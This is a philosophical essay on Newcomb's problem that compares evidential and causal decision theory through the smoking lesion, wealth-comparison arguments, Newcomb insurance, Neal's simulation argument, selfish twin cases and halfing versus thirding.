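The tickle defence got its name from a medical case, the *smoking lesion*. Susan believes that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. She prefers to smoke, whether or not she has cancer. Smoking would be bad news about her health, but abstaining would not protect her, and Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain. Ahmed agrees that she should smoke and uses the tickle defence to reconcile this with EDT, since the lesion works through a desire that Susan can notice. Neal suspects that people reach the verdict by causal reasoning and add the defence afterwards.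 Neal may be right about how people reason, but the defence still gives an evidentialist a reason to treat Susan differently from someone who cannot detect the common cause.

Neal therefore removes the tickle in his second case, where everybody wants to smoke and knows that the correlation with cancer is not causal. The lesion instead affects which decision rule people follow. Those who have it tend to reason causally and smoke, while those who lack it tend to reason evidentially and abstain. People can't tell from their desires, before choosing, whether they have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

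Ahmed and Eells both deny that such a case could arise. Ahmed argues that a lesion that caused smoking would also cause it among people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for those people, so the lesion would have to cause their smoking through something other than their decision rule. Eells argues that rational people all follow the correct rule, so a lesion cannot change which rule they follow.

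Neal answers Ahmed with a hypothetical case in which everybody has always believed in a non-causal correlation. The belief was false at first, but it divided people into smokers and abstainers according to how they reasoned, and later research found that a real correlation had appeared. He replies to Eells that, in more than fifty years of argument over Newcomb's problem, careful people trying to be rational have followed different rules. Both answers seem sufficient. Ahmed would also struggle to object in principle, because he appeals to a shared mechanism of deliberation when he discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

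It is less clear what someone in the second case should do. Neal says they should smoke. He imagines you noticing that people who seem to you to decide rationally get cancer more often than people who seem to you to decide irrationally, and doubts that it even makes sense to try to avoid cancer by acting in a way you consider irrational. But an evidentialist does not think abstaining is irrational, so the comparison assumes what Neal needs to show. Neal accepts that an evidentialist might abstain here, and asks how they would then explain why Susan should smoke in the original case. They can answer with the tickle defence. Someone can consistently smoke in the original case and abstain in this one, and a person who does so has no reason to accept the rest of Neal's argument.

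The next case brings in the boxes but leaves out individual prediction. In the *impersonal* game, the predictor estimates what proportion of a whole population would take one box. If it is more than half, everybody's opaque box holds the million, and otherwise nobody's does. Choosers learn a number R and know that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. If you think the two equally likely at first and regard yourself as typical, then after you one-box,

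P(most people one-box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing at the same values of R as in the standard game. Neal imagines playing this game with the adults of Toronto. One Torontonian's choice might be linked to the majority's through the climate, shared genes, or a book that many bought at the same shop. Your choice changes none of these things and only gives you information about the sort of population you belong to. Choosers should also know as little as possible about how their population behaves, so Neal suggests a group such as Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

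Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles this game more than it resembles Newcomb's problem, because the other player's act predicts your choice no better than it predicts any similar person's. Even very slight evidence can determine what EDT recommends. Suppose each player can either give the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. If all you know about how such people behave comes from fewer than 1,000 observed cases, evenly split, EDT recommends giving, because your own act counts as one more case and raises the probability that the other player gives by enough to outweigh the $1,000.

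Cooperation also has a moral appeal that could make EDT look better than it is, so Neal gives a voting example that lacks this appeal. A self-interested liberal is conscientious and knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She regards her decision whether to vote as evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not anyone else. According to EDT, she should stay at home, because voting would be evidence of a high conservative turnout.

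Neal's final case sets the standard game in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in what they eat, where they worship and what they read. The predictor is right 80% of the time, using church lists, library records, bowling scores or some other source unknown to you. As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, though you cannot say why. Neal argues that if you knew the full causal story, whatever it was, you would see that you should take both boxes, so you should take both even without knowing it.

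To explain why people still want to take one box, Neal borrows the idea of *quasi-magical thinking* from Shafir and Tversky. Some participants in their experiments defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. Neal thinks uncertainty about causes has the same effect on one-boxers.

The concrete setting answers one complaint, that the problem is too strange for intuitions about it to be trusted. But the step from "whatever the causes are" to "even when you do not know them" applies the principle of dominance again. An evidentialist can agree that someone who knew all the causes should take both boxes, because their choice would then give no further evidence about the forecast, but deny that the same advice applies to someone who does not know the causes.

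Moving intuitions from one case to another also calls for caution. Elga (2020), in the short play *Newcomb University*, presents two choices with the same structure. Professor Causey keeps touching special electrical outlets and getting shocks, because an outlet that has predicted the touch would deliver a worse shock to someone who held back. People who walk past are unharmed. Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor one painful shock today, because a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it foresaw that the professor would refrain. Both professors look absurd, but Causey follows CDT and Evidentia follows EDT, and almost no decision theory condemns them both. Elga concludes that the way the cases are presented misleads us about at least one of them, and that each side needs to explain why the opposite intuition is tempting. Neal's explanation is quasi-magical thinking. An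 evidentialist can instead say that people judge the smoking lesion with Susan's obvious desire in mind and then carry the verdict over to cases without such a desire.

### Paying to learn the cause

John Pollock tried to settle the matter by supposing that the chooser could find out the common cause. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), he argues that attention to how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. According to Neal, Pollock imagines a predictor that relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. Before choosing, you can take a test that reveals your variant, and therefore what is in the opaque box. The test is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Pollock says that once you know you have either variant, you should obviously take both boxes. So you should take both without the test, and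 paying $500 for it would be a waste.

Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Your choice indicates what the box contains before the test but not after it, so it can be rational to one-box before and two-box after. To rule this out, Pollock would have to assume that a change in what an act indicates never matters unless you also learn something about what the act causes. Ahmed says that assuming this at the outset would "beg the question against EDT".

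This reply is good because Pollock's inference has the same form as the student's argument against studying, which leads to a bad decision. A causal decision theorist will correctly point out that studying affects the result, while one-boxing does not affect what is in the box. But whether that difference matters is the original disagreement, and the gene test has not strengthened the case for either side.

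Would an evidentialist pay the $500? Neal thinks that in the similar case of the lesion that affects people's decision rule, EDT would recommend paying for a test and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. In fact the recommendation depends on what buying the test indicates. Suppose that half the population has each variant and that the gene predicts choices with 90% accuracy:

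| Plan | Value according to EDT |
|---|---|
| Take one box without the test | $900,000 |
| Buy the test and take both boxes, if buying it says nothing about your gene | $500,500 |
| Buy the test and take both boxes, if buying it is as good a sign of the one-box variant as one-boxing | $900,500 |

The last row is possible because the people who want the test might mostly be evidentialists, who mostly have the one-box variant. In that case, EDT recommends paying for the test. If choosing the test is not evidence of having the one-box variant, EDT recommends refusing it even when it is free.

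In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a more extreme case of the same kind. You can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Reflective evidentialists know that they would take both boxes after looking, and regard this as a sign that the box is empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate, they would pay up to $799,000 not to look. CDT never recommends paying the fee, and many people will count that in its favour. But evidentialists end up richer than causalists on average, even after paying a small fee.

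### Who ends up richer

One-boxers often appeal to that kind of result. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, most who take both leave with $1,000, and everyone can predict this. Two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box and would want you to take both boxes, whatever was in it. One-boxers are comparing different people, while two-boxers are comparing what one person got with what the same person could have got.

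Wells thinks that comparing the wealth of one-boxers and two-boxers proves little unless they had equal opportunities. In a game he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box will become far richer than a green-eyed player who always takes two, but the blue-eyed player has chosen badly and is richer only because the observer filled the box. If Newcomb's predictor scans for a brain property that one-boxers tend to have, Wells says, one-boxers are rich for the same reason. His argument fits a statistical predictor well, since it fills the box according to the kind of person you are. However, people know their own eye colour, so EDT also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. The example shows that rich people may have chosen badly, but not that one-boxers have.

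In the impersonal game, the usual gap in wealth disappears. The predictor treats everybody in the population alike, so the payoffs are:

| | Most people one-box | Most people two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers receive | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers receive | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within a single population, two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, although they expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich. An evidentialist can restore one-boxers' usual advantage by comparing several populations. If R is 0.8 and half of many equally large populations have a one-boxing majority, one-boxers average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Neal accepts that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma might do better on average in the same way if the players came from several groups, but replies that nobody can choose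 their group. The force of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore depends on whom we compare, and two-boxers will accept only comparisons between people who had the same opportunities.

Wells designed a game to meet that condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same contents. A predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box and then sets a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that you will take the box for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that you will pay. Otherwise it tosses a coin to set the light. You may look at the light before deciding, or spend $2,000 to decide without looking.

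For someone who has seen the light, and who trusts the predictor completely, EDT gives these values:

| Light | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying looks better in both cases because of what it reveals. When the light is on, for example, paying is a sign that the predictor expected payment, and if it did, the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. Before looking, however, paying for the box has an expected value of −$2,000 and taking it for free has an expected value of $1,000. Evidentialists who foresee that they would pay after looking therefore spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. Causalists look at the light, ignore it, and gain $1,000 on average. Both face the same fair coin, so Wells says that evidentialists are poorer because they choose badly,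 and concludes that EDT is false.

One objection is that evidentialists would do just as well if they could commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that causalists cannot commit in advance either, and they do well anyway.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reports another objection, which Ahmed raised in 2020. Ahmed argues that the comparison is unfair because evidentialists and causalists have different evidence at the first stage, where evidentialists expect to follow EDT later and causalists expect to follow CDT. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists expect a full box and causalists an empty one. If this makes comparisons of wealth unfair, one-boxers cannot use them either. The answer is convincing, but it protects Wells's conclusion only against people who still rely on "Why ain'cha rich?",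 because an evidentialist who gives up that argument can reject both comparisons.

Weatherson thinks they should. In his example, a chooser sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a predictor who has foreseen the chooser's plan then guesses how the coin landed. The largest prize, 400 units, goes to a chooser who says "Up" after heads when the predictor guesses wrong. After tails, EDT recommends saying "Down" for an almost certain 44. But the announcement then reveals how the coin landed, so the predictor also guesses correctly after heads and the evidentialist never wins the 400. Evidentialists average 42 units, while followers of Dmitri Gallow's causal theory always say "Up" and average 127. If the largest prize were under 60 units, evidentialists would do better, although neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use average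 wealth to decide between theories, and suspects that the same is true of anyone whose theory judges each choice only by what can still follow from it.

*Two-boxing is irrational* criticizes the "you could have done better" argument. It argues that once you expect to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify doing so is to get more than you would have got by taking one, and that this aim is not intelligible. Most causal decision theorists would answer that comparing an option with what would happen otherwise is part of choosing. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing without relying on dominance. They give counterexamples to the principle that one should always prefer a causally dominant act, and instead use a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

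### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's own attack on "You could have done better" uses a game with two stages. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After taking one box or two, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

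| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the accuracy is above 0.75, both EDT and CDT recommend betting "right" when the time comes. A causalist who foresees this will one-box or two-box depending on which forecast seems more likely. But whatever was predicted, making the opposite choice of boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more. Ahmed acknowledges that EDT has the same defect, but argues that causalists cannot use "You could have done better" against one-boxers if their own theory also fails the test.

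*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, accepts that CDT can lead to an inferior plan but denies that this is a flaw. At each stage you control only your present act, and you should treat your later acts like those of another person. Two players who defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have done better together, but neither could have brought that about alone. "You could have done better" is a fair criticism only if you could have chosen the better option, and someone who makes the two decisions at different times cannot choose a whole plan. This is a reasonable defence, though it means CDT's recommendation about the same two acts can depend on whether you choose them together or one after the other.

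Neal argues instead that a statistical predictor could not run this game, because choosers must still trust the announced accuracy after they finish deliberating, and a causalist's deliberation about the whole plan never settles. Someone inclined to two-box and bet "wrong" begins to expect a forecast of two-boxing, which makes it better to one-box and bet "wrong". But that new inclination makes a forecast of one-boxing more likely, so the original plan looks better again. Neal thinks the game is possible with a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts, and that CDT can then reach a sensible decision. Ahmed could reply that a principle of rational choice should hold in imaginary games too. That reply would not affect the blog post's defence, which applies whether or not anybody could run the game.

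## Predictors that simulate the chooser

Neal argues that no statistical predictor could be right 9,999 times in 10,000, and that such accuracy would require simulating each chooser's thoughts in detail. The simulation would have the chooser's memories and face the same decision, so the chooser could not be sure of being the original. Even a causal decision theorist would then have a reason to take only the opaque box, because the simulation's choice determines what the predictor puts in the real one.

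### The argument

In Neal's version, the predictor measures the chooser's brain and body in great detail and then runs a simulation of the coming deliberation on a fast computer. The simulation has to include the room, since a choice might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If the copy takes both, the predictor leaves the real box empty. Only then does the real chooser begin to deliberate. The argument has six steps:

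1. A predictor that is almost never wrong must simulate people's deliberation in detail.
2. A simulation that detailed is conscious, and nothing in its experience reveals that it is a simulation.
3. So anyone deliberating about the boxes should give a substantial probability to being the copy.
4. The copy wants the real chooser to have more money.
5. If you are the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which gains the real chooser $1,000,000. If you are the real chooser, one-boxing loses you $1,000.
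6. So CDT recommends one-boxing.

The copy chooses first, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real chooser chooses, so no influence runs backwards in time. You don't know which of the two choices you are making. The argument assumes that a real chooser exists outside the simulation and will receive the money.

Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) contains most of the ideas used in this argument. Lewis took simulation to be the best example of a predictive process. To forecast his choice, one could "put my replica in a replica of my predicament" and see what it did. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But Lewis never considered that he might be the replica. He stipulated that nothing the chooser does now affects whether the million is there, and a chooser who might be the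 replica cannot be sure of that. Neal finds it strange that several writers on the problem described such simulations without noticing that the chooser might be one.

Neal wrote a paper on the idea in the 1980s, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently and published it on his blog in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives a short version, which also answers Nozick's point that a friend who can see into the opaque box would want you to take both boxes. If you are the copy, the friend may not exist. A friend who does exist, and who understands the situation, will advise you to take one box. Neal's 2026 paper adds a full calculation.

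### What one-boxing is worth

The payoffs to the real chooser depend on who you are and on what the other version of you does:

| | You are real, the copy one-boxes | You are real, the copy two-boxes | You are the copy, the real chooser one-boxes | You are the copy, the real chooser two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
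| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates, so CDT has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. Neal supposes that you are equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser. Then

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even odds are far more than the argument needs. Let c be your probability of being the copy. CDT recommends one-boxing when

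c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which is true if c is greater than 1 in 1,001. For other sums of money, the break-even probability is K/(M + K). Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor runs a conscious copy, and even odds of being the copy if it does, has a c of about 0.5%. For this person, one-boxing is worth about $4,000 more than two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright had argued that a chooser who cannot rule out influencing the forecast has reason to take one box. The simulation argument describes a way such influence could occur without any strange physics.

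The low break-even point also matters when both boxes are transparent. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that EDT and CDT recommend one-boxing in this version too, under suitable assumptions about the predictor. To find out what you would do on seeing the million, the predictor has to show your copy a million. Seeing it therefore doesn't prove that the real box is full, since you might be the copy. The usual verdict of two-boxing assumes that what the chooser sees is real.

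EDT recommends one-boxing too. By Neal's calculation, its advantage for one-boxing is $999,000 × R, or nearly $999,000 for a near-perfect predictor. This is about twice CDT's figure because EDT also counts your choice as evidence of what the other version of you chooses, while CDT counts only what your choice causes. If R were 0.5, your choice would be no evidence of the other version's choice, and the two figures would be equal.

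If the predictor fills the box exactly as the copy chooses, CDT's calculation does not depend on the accuracy R. Neal also mentions a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant gets it wrong one time in ten, the copy's one-boxing raises the probability of the million from 10% to 90%, and the advantage CDT calculates for one-boxing falls to $399,500. The break-even probability of being the copy rises only to 1 in 801.

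### Whether accurate prediction needs a copy

Aaronson imagines a chooser whose thoughts wander from the predictor to a counsellor at a childhood camp. The chooser counts the letters in a few words related to the memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Since a choice could depend on any memory in this way, Aaronson calls predicting it "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably can predict everything else about you. He then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition, an accurate predictor contains a copy of you.

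The definition does not help much, because the argument needs a simulation whose experience you could mistake for your own, and no definition of "you" can show that a predictor's model has any experience. The claim about memories is more useful, but a reader of the blog objected that the predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on whatever memories you liked. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of thought, can make a decision depend on just anything. Aaronson then settled for a weaker claim, that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, at least at the moment of choosing. That is enough for the argument, because if you are thinking about something relevant to the boxes, the simulation is thinking about it too.

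Neal supports the first premise by arguing that statistics alone can't make use of very detailed information about a person. A predictor can add more and more attributes, down to the strengths of individual connections in the brain, but each person's combination soon becomes unlike any in its data. To use such detail, the predictor would need to know how brains work and calculate what this person's brain will do. The argument is persuasive for people whose decisions depend on which memory happens to come to mind, but many people are easier to predict. The reader who had asked about small parts of the brain later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could just check whether you had accepted it. It would then predict that you will one-box without simulating anything, and you would do better to take both boxes.

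This difficulty is serious for anyone who infers from the predictor's record alone that it must use simulations. A predictor could simulate only the waverers, forecast everybody else's choices from a questionnaire, and still be right almost every time. But the argument requires only a 1 in 1,001 chance that the chooser is a copy, and it would be hard for choosers to be so sure they were predicted from a questionnaire that they could put the chance any lower. The difficulty does not arise if the chooser knows that the predictor simulates everyone, as Neal assumes in his calculation.

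### Whether a person can be copied

Under classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule in the chooser's body as precisely as it liked and calculate what would happen next. Quantum physics rules this out. By the no-cloning theorem, no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed, so the predictor cannot make a perfect copy of a person. The room would also be difficult to isolate perfectly, and anything that leaked in could affect the real chooser but not the copy.

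Aaronson observed that the predictor does not need to foresee quantum events, since it could fill the box with the same probability that the chooser will one-box. But he conceded that learning enough about someone's brain state to calculate that probability might violate the theorem.

The predictor may not need a perfect copy, however. A less exact one could be enough if thinking depends only on fairly coarse features of the brain, which the predictor could measure without disturbing it much, but nobody knows whether it does. In 2006, Neal said that simulation might be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. He now thinks it is probably possible in principle to create a conscious being very like the chooser, but that for some people the two would quite often decide differently, because a small error in a memory or in the timing of a reaction could change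 the decision.

Errors in the simulation limit the predictor's accuracy much more than they weaken the case for one-boxing. The copy has to resemble you closely enough that you cannot tell whether you are the copy or the original, but it does not have to choose as you do. A poor simulation does make the predictor's nearly perfect record harder to explain, so if that record was your only reason to suspect a simulation, you have less reason to suspect one.

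The physical difficulty disappears when the chooser is artificial. Engineers design digital computers so that their states can be copied exactly, whatever the quantum behaviour of the hardware. If an AI system deliberates in an artificial environment without outside input, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and know the choice in advance with certainty. Neal does not assume that the right choice for such a system is the same as for a human. The right choice may depend on whether two identical runs contain two conscious beings or one, and he finds both answers awkward. If there are two, a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also contain two. If there is only one, a barely perceptible difference in a colour seen in one run might be enough to create a second.

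### Whether you could know that you are real

Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states interact with one another and with its surroundings, not on what the system is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. If the simulation were instead a "zombie", philosophers' term for something that functions just like a person but has no experience, you would know that you were not the simulation, because you know that you have experience. Neal thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes.

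A chooser who doubts functionalism but does not reject it should still one-box. If you give functionalism a 10% chance of being true, and even odds of being the copy if it is, your probability of being the copy is around 5%, about fifty times the break-even figure. Cooper and colleagues suggest a version of the argument that does not depend on consciousness, in which perhaps you should identify with anything that behaves exactly as you do, including a prediction that always matches your act, even if the predictor never simulates you. This would extend the argument to every accurate predictor, but it is much harder to believe, because you would have to think that a prediction written in a notebook could wonder what it is, as a simulated person might.

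Suppose instead that the predictor tells the real chooser, "You are the real one." If the chooser can rely on this, one-boxing only loses them $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing again. However, it is difficult for an accurate predictor to give this message because, as Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, a simulation no longer serves its purpose if we know whether we are in it. A copy that knew it was simulated could one-box to get the opaque box filled, and the real chooser, knowing they were real, could then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, so the predictor would be wrong about everyone who reasoned this way.

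To avoid this, the predictor has to give the copy the same message, in which case you learn nothing from hearing it. A message can also be partly reliable. If you start from even odds, CDT recommends taking both boxes only when the message is more than 1,000 times as likely to reach a real chooser as a copy. The usual rules are also partly false for the copy, who is told that the predictor has already filled the box when it has not, so one could deny that the simulated version is a Newcomb problem. Neal accepts that as a possible reading, but says that no genuine Newcomb problem can then have a near-perfect predictor.

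### Whether the copy cares about the money

The copy will never spend anything, because the predictor will presumably shut it down soon after it chooses. If you care only about what happens to you, your choice therefore matters to you only if you are real. If you are equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser, CDT values two-boxing at $500 more than one-boxing, while EDT still recommends one-boxing, so the two theories disagree again.

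Aaronson builds concern for the real chooser into the problem by assuming that the goal is to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns. In 2006, Neal suggested that the copy might feel sympathy for the real chooser, or that you might have meant all along to give the money to charity. The charity version is the strongest, since a donation does the same good whoever decides on it, but the standard problem is about people who want the money for themselves.

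In his later paper, Neal argues that a selfish copy would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. Its thoughts are nearly identical to the real chooser's, and it is never sure that it is not the real chooser. You also change from minute to minute, so if you cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble you, you would have no reason to care about your own future.

This argument has two problems. A selfish person can care about tomorrow's self because that self will develop from today's and remember it, but the real chooser does not develop from the copy and will remember none of the copy's experiences. Decision theorists also do not usually tell people what to want, so it would be odd if the case for one-boxing depended on ruling out a preference.

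Neal's argument requires much less than full concern, though. At even odds of being the copy, one-boxing is better if the copy values a dollar for the real chooser more than a tenth of a cent for itself. Most people would probably care that much about someone who shares their whole past, but the argument fails for anyone who is completely selfish.

### Twins who care only about themselves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that uncertainty about who you are cannot rescue CDT, mainly because of a case where that uncertainty makes no difference. In this case, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away and give both of you exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. You will both make the same choice, so you will both receive $1,000,000 or both receive $1,000.

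CDT recommends taking the thousand rather than sending your twin the million. Your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get $1,000 more by taking the thousand. Not knowing which twin you are doesn't change the recommendation, because both face the same payoffs. Carlsmith thinks taking the thousand is crazy. Suppose you begin 99% sure that your twin will take it. Under CDT, taking the thousand is then worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. But you know that if you send a million you will also receive one, so you should expect $1,000,000 from sending it.

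He adds that twins who can tell themselves apart, say by the colour of their hats, should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated. He also doubts that a Newcomb predictor must run a simulation that you might be. He says his own reason for one-boxing does not depend on the possibility that he is a simulation. He imagines practising against the predictor with play money and finding the opaque box full every time he takes only that box. After enough rounds, he would feel that he could decide what the box contained.

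Lewis had already given the causalist reply that it is rational to take the thousand, however alike the two players are and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because each is better off than if he had declined it. For a causalist, the $10,000 measures what sending the million would bring about, given what you now believe about your twin, rather than what cooperators will receive. Carlsmith counts only outcomes in which the twins match, while Lewis holds the twin's choice fixed, which is the same disagreement as the one about infallible predictors.

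Leslie thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. In Leslie's example, you have a perfect double in the other half of the universe, and you want a bird there killed. You need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird in your own half. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", which is not real causation but guarantees the result just as well. A causalist can agree about the guarantee and still deny that it gives you a reason to throw the stone.

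Neal defends defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma for people who are only roughly alike, not exact copies. He thinks our discomfort with it is moral, and comes from rejecting the assumption that the players care nothing for each other. He would be partly right about Carlsmith's twins, because CDT would recommend sending the million if each twin valued a dollar for the other at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. But Carlsmith specified selfish twins, and it is not a moral complaint that they foreseeably end up with a thousand each when they could have had a million.

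The twins do not refute the simulation argument, which claims only that CDT recommends one-boxing when the copy cares and the chooser might be the copy. But they show that the argument cannot make CDT agree with every strong intuition about copies and predictors. Someone who hoped it would must either take the thousand, as Lewis would, or give up CDT. Some philosophers have taken a third course, with theories that Cooper and colleagues contrast with the simulation approach. On these theories, you choose something more abstract than a physical act, such as what your way of deciding recommends. This choice settles both the act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument you control only one or the other. Such theories can tell selfish twins to cooperate.

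### What is left of the case for EDT

The case for EDT has always looked strongest when prediction is nearly perfect, because one-boxing then seems obviously right and EDT seems to explain why. If Neal's premises are correct, CDT also recommends one-boxing in that case, so the intuition is not evidence for one theory over the other. The theories still disagree about less accurate predictors that sort people into categories, but one-boxing seems less obviously right there, and Neal thinks it is wrong.

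How much this argument weakens the case for EDT depends on its weakest premises. If a predictor could be almost perfect without simulating anyone, or if the chooser were completely selfish, EDT and CDT would again recommend different choices. Many people would probably still want to take one box in those cases, and only EDT would recommend it.

The simulation argument may not be the source of people's intuition that they should one-box. Neal suspected that people add the tickle defence to the smoking lesion case as an afterthought, and one could suspect the same of his own argument. Hardly anyone who one-boxes against a near-perfect predictor is thinking about being a simulation, and the *Scientific American* readers who one-boxed after doing the calculation had used EDT's formula. Neal can reply that they reached the right answer for the wrong reason, but an evidentialist can say the same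 about people who think Susan should smoke.

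## Unreliable simulations and the chance of being one

The simulation argument is simplest when the predictor always runs a copy of the chooser and fills the box according to the copy's choice. If the predictor makes mistakes, the chooser also has to work out how likely they are to be a copy. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation so good that you could not tell whether you were in it, yet only 70% accurate at predicting your choice. But a simulating predictor could be that inaccurate if it simulated people only some of the time.

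Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor of this kind that tosses a fair coin. After heads, it simulates nobody and decides at random whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. After tails, it runs a copy of the chooser and fills the box if the copy takes one box. Its forecasts are right half the time after heads and always after tails, so its accuracy is 75%. One-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing, and a policy of always one-boxing is optimal ex ante. CDT's recommendation depends on how likely you are to be the copy, and there are two rival ways to calculate that probability.

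### Halfing and thirding

You could be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the copy after tails, and you can't see which you are. According to *halfing*, you would have faced the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them is no evidence about the coin. Heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, and the real chooser and the copy split the tails half equally, so your probability of being the copy is 1/4. According to *thirding*, each position has a probability of 1/3, because over many games equal numbers of choosers occupy the three positions.

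The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, and thirders say 1/3.

Against the 75% predictor, CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, because both probabilities are far above the break-even figure of 1 in 1,001. One-boxing is worth $249,250 more than two-boxing for a halfer and about $332,667 more for a thirder. The two rules lead to different choices only when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose it runs a simulation with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random. Its accuracy is then

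R = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2.

With K in the transparent box and M possibly in the opaque one, CDT recommends one-boxing under these conditions:

| | Probability of being the copy | CDT one-boxes if | M = 1,000 × K | M = 10 × K | M = 2 × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | t/2 | R > 1/2 + K/(M + K) | 0.501 | 0.591 | 0.833 |
| Thirding | t/(1 + t) | R > 1/2 + K/(2M) | 0.5005 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

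A causalist who uses thirding one-boxes exactly when EDT recommends it. One who uses halfing one-boxes only with a more accurate predictor, and so earns less on average when the accuracy falls between the two thresholds. If the boxes hold $1,000 and $2,000 and the predictor is 80% accurate, one-boxing pays $1,600 on average and two-boxing $1,400. In this case CDT recommends one-boxing with thirding but two-boxing with halfing.

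With thirding, CDT recommends the same choice as EDT. If you switch from two-boxing to one-boxing as a policy, any copy of you switches too, and the average gain is t × M − K. CDT counts only what each chooser's own act causes, and thirding weights each position by how often somebody occupies it. CDT's figure is therefore (t × M − K) / (1 + t), where 1 + t is the average number of choosers per game. For the 75% predictor, that is $499,000 / 1.5. Dividing by 1 + t never changes whether the figure is positive.

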